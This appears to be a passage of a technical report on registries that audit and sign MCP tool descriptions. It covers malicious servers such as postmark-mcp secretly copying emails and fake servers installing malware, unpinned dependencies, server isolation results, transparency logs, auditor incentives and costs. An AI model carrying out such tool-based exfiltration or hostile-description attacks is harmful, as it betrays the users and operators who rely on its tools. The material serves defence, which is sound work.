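If a publisher changes a tool's code but not its definition, as with the wallpaper tool that began searching for financial files, hashes and signatures of the definition cannot detect the change. Any other check that uses only the definition will also give the same result as before. To detect the change, the host needs evidence about the code or the server's behaviour.

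#### How much damage `postmark-mcp` did

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package and sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi said these were guesses, and they are probably too high. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Some may have come from automated systems or repeated installations.

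OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16. OSV published the record on 26 September, nine days after that version came out.

#### What a registry could have done

The approved text by itself would not have protected anyone, but three other parts of a well-run registry could have:

- **Name checks:** Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. A registry that asked the company would have refused the name or marked the package as unofficial.
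- **Package hashes:** Version 1.0.16 had different code from version 1.0.15, so its hash would not have matched the audited package. The host would have hidden the tool until an auditor had examined the new version.
- **Revocation:** The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove the copies already on users' computers. A registry could have withdrawn its approval, and hosts would have stopped offering the tool to the model.

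The second measure works only for local servers, because outsiders cannot hash a remote server's code. OpenAI's directory has the same limitation. OX Security points out that even a public repository doesn't solve this, because a remote server may run different code from what its publisher shows.

### Changes that the publisher did not make

A local server can change even if its publisher does nothing. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test at Corelight, a network-security company. An administrator's computer was set to run one exact release of an MCP server, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one that handled cryptography. The program that started the server fixed the version of the main package but downloaded fresh copies of the others whenever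 it rebuilt the installation.

Attackers can target the supporting packages. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and tried to steal keys belonging to AI coding assistants. A description registry would not have detected the attack unless its records also covered the supporting packages.

Corelight found the same weakness in the recommended installation of 23 of the 35 servers it reviewed. It then froze five servers by installing every package once from a list of hashes and turning off update checks. The installed packages did not change over two weeks and 457 starts.

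A frozen installation can keep old packages that contain known vulnerabilities. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the normal installation would have fetched. A registry that approves frozen installations therefore has to review and release security updates quickly.

### Malware that runs before the first tool call

The order of the host's checks matters too, because a malicious server can install malware as soon as the host starts it. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported in December on servers that did this on Windows computers while posing as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes a test by Apiiro, the security company that found the servers, in which one fetched its hidden payload about 18 seconds after starting.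 It also reports that part of the malware tampered with the clipboard, and that the wallets connected to that part had received about $49,900 since February.

Approval prompts for tool calls could not stop this attack because the malware ran without a tool call. Replacing the descriptions would also have come too late, because a host normally has to start a local server before it can request the list of tools. A registry could have prevented the attack only if the host had looked up the package first and refused to start a server without a record. For local servers, the host should therefore check the package's hash before running any of its code, and check the tool definitions afterwards.

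### What permissions, isolation and monitoring add

If an auditor or a hash check misses a change, an operator can still limit what the server can do. Suppose the approved record allows `upload_file` to contact only files.example, and the operator blocks every other address. If a new version tries to send a second copy elsewhere, the attempt will be blocked, which will warn the operator that something has changed.

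The same restriction would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`. The server had permission to send email through Postmark, and it sent the hidden copy the same way. To catch it, the operator would have had to compare the recipients in each tool call with those in Postmark's records, or put a filter between the server and Postmark to reject additional recipients. Network restrictions work well only when an attack requires a connection that the tool doesn't need for its normal work.

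Another option is to isolate servers from each other, so that data from one cannot reach another without permission. Maloyan and Namiot measured the effect on attacks that spread between servers and on ordinary tasks:

| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

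Complete isolation stops most of these attacks but also prevents agents from completing a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete, since many useful tasks combine several tools. Asking the user is a reasonable compromise in theory, but the 31.7% figure depends on people reading every request carefully, which Maloyan and Namiot doubt they do. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The conflict between isolation and usefulness should persist, because it comes more from the tasks than from the models.

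Isolation also does not stop a server from misusing data it needs for its own job, such as the emails an email server has to receive. Maloyan and Namiot list such misuse among the attacks that AttestMCP does not address.

Operators have fewer options with remote servers, because they cannot confine the server or see where it sends data. They can give the agent short-lived credentials with few permissions, leave out information the tool doesn't need, and repeat the auditor's tests from accounts the publisher cannot recognize. None of this will reliably reveal a publisher who secretly keeps a copy of what users send.

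### The objection that a registry concentrates power

A single registry shared by everyone would be an attractive target. GitGuardian drew this lesson from Smithery, where one credential gave access to thousands of servers. A description registry would not need to hold users' API keys, so it would be a less valuable target than Smithery. But a stolen signing key could still affect every host that accepted it.

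The registry would also have a lot of influence over the market for tools. Whoever writes the descriptions can favour one company without saying anything false, as happened by accident in the Cartograph tests. A registry owner that also sold tools could describe its own in more detail, or take longer to review a competitor's update. Such favouritism would be harder to prove than a hidden command, because each description could be accurate.

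#### Central, federated and web-of-trust authorities

One reply is to divide the power to approve tools. Maloyan and Namiot compare three arrangements for the authorities that would certify servers, and the same choices exist for descriptions:

| Arrangement | Who approves | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One authority | Simple key management and easy revocation | A single point of failure |
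| Federated | Several authorities that recognize each other | Flexible, with no single owner | Complicated coordination |
| Web of trust | Users and organizations vouch for each other | No central body | Users have to decide whom to believe |

Maloyan and Namiot chose the federated model for AttestMCP. Companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would each run an authority for their own products and accept one another's certificates. They would share a list of withdrawn certificates, with a deadline of four hours for emergencies and 24 hours for other cases. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that these proposals would burden an ecosystem that relies on volunteers.

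Federation reduces dependence on one company, but it can increase the number of keys worth stealing. If every host accepts approvals from all the members, the least careful member determines how safe everyone is. A host could avoid this by requiring two members to approve any tool that sends data, spends money or deletes things. Federation also limits market power less than it might seem to, because the proposed members are companies that make hosts, and some also offer tools.

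A web of trust suits experts who know each other, but it would be too demanding for most people who just want their agent to read a calendar. A central registry makes sense within one company, where the operator already controls the agents. For public tools, a federation that requires two approvals for risky tools seems the best of the three.

#### Several auditors

Two auditors are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that AI agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a majority vote among them helps little. Two auditors who both asked the same model to read the code would have the same problem. It would be better for one to examine the code and the other to test the running server.

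Auditors who work separately will also write different descriptions. The host needs one exact text, so the second auditor should check and sign the first auditor's description instead of writing another.

### What a public log can reveal

A public log lets outsiders check what a registry has approved. In June 2026, the IETF published a standard for such logs as RFC 9943, known as SCITT. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software in mind, but it accepts signed statements of any kind. A description registry could use it like this:

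1. An auditor signs a record that contains the tool's identity and its approved description.
2. The auditor sends the record to a transparency service, which keeps the log.
3. The service checks the signature and its own published rules, then adds the record to the log. The log is append-only, which means that nobody can later change, delete or reorder the entries without leaving evidence.
4. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the record.
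5. The host accepts the description only if it comes with a receipt from a service that the host trusts. It can check the receipt without going online.

Requiring every description to appear in a public log makes secret, targeted attacks much riskier. A dishonest registry could not send one company a hostile description without first putting it in the log, where the tool's publisher and everyone else could read it. Someone who stole the registry's key would also have to log the description, and the registry could watch the log for records it had not issued.

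The log's operator might also cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Birkholz and colleagues require a single sequence of entries that everyone can compare with their receipts, so two people who compared what they were shown could prove that the operator had cheated. A record can also have receipts from several independent services, and an attacker would then have to corrupt every service whose receipt the host requires.

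A log has clear limits, however:

- **False descriptions:** A receipt proves that the auditor made a statement, not that the statement is true.
- **Missing records:** An auditor can keep a record out of the log. Hosts therefore have to reject any description that comes without a receipt.
- **Outdated descriptions:** An old record's receipt remains valid after the auditor has corrected the description, so hosts still need a current list of records.
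- **Stolen keys:** The log can reveal that somebody has misused a key, but RFC 9943 leaves the method of revoking it to others.
- **Changed servers:** If a publisher changes only the server's code, there is no new description to log.

Somebody also has to read the log. Otherwise, a hostile description can stay there unnoticed, and even an attentive reader may not react before it reaches the first victims. RFC 9943 allows services to store only a hash of each statement to protect confidential data. A description registry should log the full text, because outsiders cannot judge a description from its hash.

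### Who pays the auditor?

Careful auditing costs money, and publishers have little reason to pay for it while nobody can tell good tools from bad. Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which used-car buyers cannot tell which cars are sound and so will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the average quality falls further.

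Something similar can happen with tools. Suppose two publishers offer document converters that both claim to keep files on the user's computer. One has spent months making sure of this, and the other's tool uploads the files. If the descriptions are equally convincing, agents will choose both about equally often. The careful publisher gets nothing for the extra work and eventually gives up or stops being careful, so users are left with more careless tools.

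Mittal expresses the remedy as a condition. Honesty pays when *c* > *g*, where *g* is what a provider gains from a false claim and *c* is the total cost of keeping the claim up, including passing tests and losing business later. In an invented example, a false claim brings in $1,000, fooling the audit costs $200, and the provider has a 50% chance of losing a $2,000 deposit. The expected cost is 200 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $1,200, so the provider would lose $200 on average by lying. Without the deposit, it would gain $800.

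This is an economic argument, and Mittal does not measure whether honest providers are leaving. But it explains why good descriptions are unlikely to become the norm without some checking.

The choice of who pays also affects what auditors find:

- If publishers pay, they can take their business to the most lenient auditor.
- If operators pay, each has a reason to wait for another to fund the audit, since everyone can use the published description.
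- If host makers pay, the auditor has less reason to please outside publishers but more reason to go easy on the host maker's own tools.

To keep auditors honest, Mittal suggests that they publish tests others can repeat and deposit money that goes to harmed users if a repeat test shows that the auditor exaggerated. Mittal also suggests that users consult several auditors and give less weight to any whose predictions turn out too optimistic. A user who trusts no auditor can still run tests alone, though at greater cost.

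Mittal concedes that a publisher and an auditor could still profit from working together until users saw enough bad results. A public log would expose an invented test result, but not an auditor who picked only tests the tool was likely to pass.

A registry could reduce the temptation by pooling fees from host makers and publishers and assigning auditors itself, so that publishers could not choose their own auditors. Repeatable tests would keep auditors honest about claims that others can check, such as which address `upload_file` contacts.

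## What does a description registry cost to run and to use?

Whoever funds a description registry pays for writing the descriptions, for updating them when tools change, and for anything they add to the cost of an agent's tasks. Software can write a description for about a cent, and reading it adds almost nothing to the cost of a task. Human review and updates cost far more.

### Writing the descriptions

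With Gemini 3 Flash, TRUSTDESC took 25.7 seconds to write a description from a tool's code, at a cost of $0.013. About 70% of the time and money went into the last stage, in which an agent tries out the tool to test each claim. Ye and colleagues also used the open model gpt-oss-120b, which took 36.3 seconds and had no fees, but ran on a server with four professional graphics cards.

These sums stay small even for a huge catalogue. Chen and colleagues collected 64,611 servers. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, studied 103 servers with 856 tools, or about eight each. At that rate, the full catalogue would contain about 517,000 tools. For comparison, suppose a human reviewer spends 15 minutes on each tool and costs $50 an hour:

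| Who does the work | Cost per tool | Time per tool | Cost for 517,000 tools | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTDESC with Gemini 3 Flash | $0.013 | 25.7 seconds | $6,700 | 3,700 hours |
| TRUSTDESC with GPT-5.2 | $0.067 | 97.3 seconds | $35,000 | 14,000 hours |
| TRUSTDESC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.106 | 52.0 seconds | $55,000 | 7,500 hours |
| Human reviewer | $12.50 | 15 minutes | $6.5 million | 129,000 hours |

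Software can process many tools at once and finish in days, while the human review would take one person about 72 years. The totals depend heavily on the number of tools per server, and would roughly double at 17 tools per server, the average across Cartograph's 22 servers.

The $6,700 also assumes that TRUSTDESC can handle every tool, but it cannot handle several kinds:

- **Closed and remote tools:** TRUSTDESC needs the source code.
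- **Tools in other programming languages:** The current version reads only Python and TypeScript. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 servers, of which about 71% used Python, TypeScript or a mix of TypeScript and JavaScript.
- **Tools that don't run:** The last stage needs a working server, and Chen and colleagues got only about 58% of their servers running well enough to study.
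- **Tools that require a paid account:** The auditor would have to buy one.

Tools that move money or send messages would also need a safe test environment, because TRUSTDESC checks its claims by carrying out real tasks.

Eight of the 20 servers in Ye and colleagues' sample were ruled out because they were remote or needed paid accounts. Human review of the same share of the full catalogue, 40%, would cost about $2.6 million, while TRUSTDESC would describe the rest for about $4,000. A sample of 20 is too small to estimate that share reliably, but whatever it is, nearly all the money would go on tools that software can't describe. Fifteen minutes of review is also optimistic for a closed server, because an auditor has to test it from the outside.

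### Keeping them current

Any new release of a tool can make its description false. Schipper counted 3,657 releases a day. If each server has eight tools, a registry that rewrote all of a server's descriptions after each release would produce about 29,000 descriptions a day. At TRUSTDESC's lowest price, this would cost about $380 a day, so within 18 days the updates would cost more than the original catalogue. Reviewing all the new descriptions by hand would take about 900 people working eight hours a day.

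A registry can avoid much of this work by rewriting a description only when the tool's own code has changed. TRUSTDESC already separates each tool's code from the rest of the server, so the registry could store a hash of that code and compare it after each release. It would still have to track changes to outside libraries, which TRUSTDESC does not examine.

#### How long approval takes

For publishers, the wait for approval can matter more than the price. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer who had added tools and changed an input schema reported a review of about two weeks. A staff member replied that submissions had increased greatly and that adding capacity would take another two to three weeks.

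Other developers waited much longer. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer said they had waited almost two months for approval of a small fix to an app's display. Another described a first review that took about two and a half months and ended in a mistaken rejection, which OpenAI reversed on appeal. Replies to OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* mention approvals taking 60 to 90 days and one app that was rejected four times, with a wait of one to two weeks each time.

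People mostly post in such threads when something has gone wrong, so these reports are not a reliable guide to the average wait. The reports also probably predate OpenAI's switch to continuous review.

Much of the delay seems to have been time spent waiting in queues. One developer's server records showed that testing had finished weeks before the decision arrived. The OpenAI staff member later said the company had deliberately slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems, and asked developers to report any wait of more than a week. OpenAI's reviewers also run test cases and check privacy policies, so a registry that checked only descriptions would have less to do.

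Continuous review can still cause delays. OpenAI pauses automatic updates while a publisher appeals a finding, so contesting one held change delays all the others. If a submission needs a full review, OpenAI doesn't estimate how long it will take and refuses requests to speed it up.

### A new parameter, day by day

Suppose the publisher of `get_forecast` adds an optional parameter, `days`, so that users can ask for a shorter forecast. Approval takes two weeks, and hosts may use a stored list of approved records for up to two days. The effect depends on whether a host keeps using the old definition or insists that the server's declaration match the approved one exactly:

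| Day | What happens | Host that keeps the old definition | Host that requires an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The publisher deploys the new server | The model leaves out `days`, and the server returns seven days as before | The host hides the tool |
| 1 | The registry detects the change and starts a review | No change | The tool stays hidden |
| 14 | The auditor signs the new definition | The model can use `days` once the host refreshes its list | The tool returns once the host refreshes its list |
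| 16 | The last stored lists expire | Every host has the new definition | Every host has the new definition |

If `days` were a required parameter, every call from a host with the old definition would fail until that host received the new one. The publisher therefore has to keep accepting calls without `days` until day 16.

The exact-match rule is safer, because the old description may no longer be true of the new server. But users lose a working tool for two weeks over a harmless improvement. A registry can avoid this gap by letting publishers submit a new declaration before they deploy it. OpenAI's scans don't allow this, because they read the definitions from the live server. The developer who started the *Clarification* thread had noticed that reviewers could see the new version only if the publisher had already put it live.

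To maintain compatibility, publishers run old and new behaviour side by side. The OpenAI staff member said teams generally keep old tools for another two or three submitted versions. *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission* advised a team changing its connection method to support both methods until few users needed the old one.

This is harder when a publisher changes the meaning of an existing parameter, because the server can't determine which definition the model received. One developer in the *Clarification* thread asked OpenAI to send a version number when it connects to a server, so that the server could respond accordingly. A description registry could solve the problem by having hosts include the record's version in every tool call.

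Companies that approve their own tools face the same lag. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a new optional parameter may work with an old snapshot, but an incompatible change can cause errors until an administrator refreshes the tool. The administrator sees what has changed, and new actions stay off by default. In *MCP App updates / notification*, a developer complained that ChatGPT didn't tell users they had to reconnect an app after an update, so many assumed the app was broken.

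### Urgent security fixes

A publisher can repair a remote server quickly if the fix changes only its code. In OpenAI's directory, for example, such a fix needs no approval. Local servers take longer to repair because a host that checks package hashes will reject the new version until an auditor approves it. Until then, users have to run a version with a known flaw or do without the tool.

Some fixes also change the definition, for example by removing a dangerous parameter. If the host keeps the old definition, the model may continue to use a parameter that the server now rejects. A registry could immediately release changes that only remove abilities, and review additions before releasing them. This rule needs exceptions, because removing a parameter called `ask_first` might remove a safeguard.

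An express queue for security fixes makes sense, but each fix should still get the full check, because an attacker can also label an update as urgent. TRUSTDESC took less than two minutes per description with every model tested, and a reviewer can focus on what changed between versions. A few hours should be enough for most fixes if a reviewer is available to start at once.

### Tools that vary by user, and private tools

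Some servers offer different tools to different customers. A sales database, for example, may let each company define its own fields, which then appear as tool parameters. OpenAI lets publishers submit a server address pattern with a placeholder for the customer's name, plus one real address for testing. It accepts such patterns only from developers it already trusts, which is sensible because reviewers can see the tool definitions at the test address but not those at the other addresses.

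A registry that approved every version separately would need 4,000 records for eight tools that differed for each of 500 customers. TRUSTDESC could write them for about $52 if the code were available, but reviewing them by hand would take 1,000 hours. It would take less work for the registry to approve the shared part of each definition and for each customer's administrator to approve that customer's own fields.

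Private tools don't belong in a public registry because its auditors usually can't reach them and its log would reveal details of a company's internal systems. OpenAI similarly tells developers to submit only plugins meant for the public, and makes companies responsible for checking their own custom servers. A company has to do all the work of describing its private tools itself, but forty tools at 15 minutes each would take only ten hours.

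### What the descriptions add to each task

Ye and colleagues measured whether TRUSTDESC's descriptions made an agent slower or more expensive. They tested a short form, with a summary and notes on each input, and a full form that also lists what the tool can do. Both figures are averages over the four models that wrote the descriptions, compared with the publishers' text:

| Change at run time | Short form | Full form |
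|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | +4.0% | +0.3% |
| Time per task | +0.2% | −1.7% |
| Number of tool calls | +1.9% | −2.4% |

The full form added less to the cost than the short form, despite being longer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to fewer failed or unnecessary calls. Agents also completed slightly more tasks with the full form (87.7%) than with the short form (86.3%). These differences are small, and the effect on cost ranged from a 2.6% saving to a 6.4% increase, depending on the model. The comparison includes only tasks that the agent completed with all three sets of descriptions, so it excludes money wasted on failures. Even so, a registry's text is unlikely to make agents noticeably more expensive to run.

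The host also has to check signatures and forward calls. In Cartograph, checking a signed card took less than a millisecond. In a test by Agyemang and colleagues, ten calls through their proxy averaged 681 milliseconds and ten direct calls averaged 676. The 5-millisecond difference is within the normal variation between calls, and the median difference was one millisecond.

In both cases, most of the time went into starting the server and connecting to it, which Cartograph does for every call. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that keeping connections open would cut a call to about 50 milliseconds. The same 5 milliseconds would then be about 10% of the total, though still too short for a user to notice.

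Neither experiment included a separate registry on the internet. A host can fetch and store the records in advance, so most tasks would not have to wait for the registry.

### Where Cartograph's savings come from

Agyemang and colleagues report that Cartograph cut the text an agent must process by nearly 99%, from 42,450 tokens to 475. The original total was 38,250 tokens for 374 tool definitions plus an estimated 4,200 for the agent's reasoning about them. With Cartograph, the agent reads 169 tokens for its three proxy tools and 306 for the five tools a search returns.

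Nearly all of this saving comes from the search. The signature does not shorten the model's context, and a search over the publishers' own descriptions would also return only five tools. An operator who already uses tool search would therefore probably save little or nothing more by adding a description registry.

The measured search was also favourable because its results were short. The five results averaged 61 tokens each, compared with about 102 for definitions across the catalogue. Five definitions of average length would raise the total to about 680 tokens, still a saving of about 98%. A search over all 374 tools took 375 milliseconds, much longer than the proxy needed to forward a call.

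The disadvantage of search is that it can miss the right tool. Agyemang and colleagues wrote 49 requests, each with one correct tool, and counted how often each method found it:

| Search method | Correct tool ranked first | Correct tool in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 19 of 49 | 29 of 49 |
| Cartograph with template descriptions for all servers | 22 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
| Cartograph with richer descriptions for some servers | 24 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

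When Agyemang and colleagues mixed rich and poor descriptions, recall (the share of correct tools that appeared in the top five) fell from 0.816 to 0.776. Cartograph chooses servers before it ranks their tools, so it may exclude a poorly described server in the first step.

However, the fall amounts to two requests out of 49, and the mixed descriptions put the correct tool first for two more requests. The researchers wrote the requests themselves and covered only 13 of the 22 servers. The result is a good reason to test for the problem, but weak evidence of its size. Agyemang and colleagues expect rich descriptions for all 22 servers to work best, but they have not tested this.

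A new registry will have both kinds of description for a while, since it can't describe every tool on the first day. It could give every tool a short description in the same style before adding detail to any of them. It could also prepare a complete new set and switch the search to it in one step.

### Do better descriptions help agents?

Replacing publishers' text may not make agents less successful, because many publishers write too little, even though they know their tools best. Of the 52 tools that Ye and colleagues tested, seven had no descriptions of their inputs and 19 had only minimal descriptions. Hasan and colleagues found at least one weakness in 97.1% of 856 descriptions, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

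A vague description can send an agent to the wrong tool. In one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add up five spreadsheet cells. The publisher's description of `apply_formula` was so brief that the agent instead used a general writing tool, which skipped the formula checks. With TRUSTDESC's description, the agent chose `apply_formula`.

Missing details can also raise the cost of using a tool. Hasan and colleagues describe a tool for historical share prices whose text mentions a start and an end but omits the parameters' names and the date format. When users asked about one month, the model requested several years of prices, which made the answers slower and more expensive. After a second version of the server named both date parameters and specified their format, the model requested only the period it needed.

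Hasan and colleagues then used language models to fill in everything the descriptions lacked, and tested agents on the MCP-Universe benchmark. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67.46%, and results got worse in 16.67% of cases. If an agent went from completing 50 of 100 tasks to completing 56, but took two thirds more steps, each completed task would cost about 50% more, assuming every step cost the same.

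This looks much worse than Ye and colleagues' result, but theirs covers only tasks the agent could complete anyway. Hasan and colleagues also found that shorter descriptions often worked as well as the fullest ones, and that leaving out examples did not measurably reduce success. An auditor should therefore state the tool's purpose, inputs and limits precisely and leave out the rest.

Wang and colleagues studied how descriptions affect the choice between competing tools. They took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, improved the descriptions of one server in each group, and gave 1,000 requests to GPT-4o mini, an older model. It chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random choice. They did not report how often the model chose that server before the change, so the effect of the new descriptions could be larger or smaller than this comparison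 suggests.

The five servers did the same job, so sending more requests to one of them did not necessarily help users. For a registry, the result mainly indicates how much business uneven descriptions could shift between servers.

A registry could still lose information that only the publisher has, such as contractual usage limits or planned changes. It can ask publishers for these details and have the auditor include the useful ones. The evidence suggests that a competent outsider can describe a tool at least as well as its publisher usually does.

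### For whom is it worth the cost?

A company whose agents handle sensitive data with a fairly stable set of tools has the strongest case for a description registry. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each tool in a catalogue the size of Cartograph's, which has 374, would cost about $4,700 at $50 an hour. If a serious leak would cost the company $500,000, the review would pay for itself by lowering the chance of a leak by about one percentage point. Reviewing updates would add to the cost, but the company can choose when to accept them and keep several versions running during a change.

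Large public directories also have a good case for running a registry, because they can spread the cost over many users. Even the $6.5 million review of 517,000 tools would cost only 65 cents per user for a directory with ten million users. A directory could start with the most popular and the riskiest tools. OpenAI already pays for scans, storage and human reviewers, so having those reviewers also write the descriptions should add fairly little to its costs.

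Individuals and small companies would do better to use a shared registry than to run their own, or to install a few tools from publishers they already trust with the same data and pin the definitions. A team that writes its own tools and changes them several times a day also has little to gain from a registry, because the same people control the code, the descriptions and the agent. A two-week approval process would do them more harm than good, and ordinary code review can cover the descriptions.
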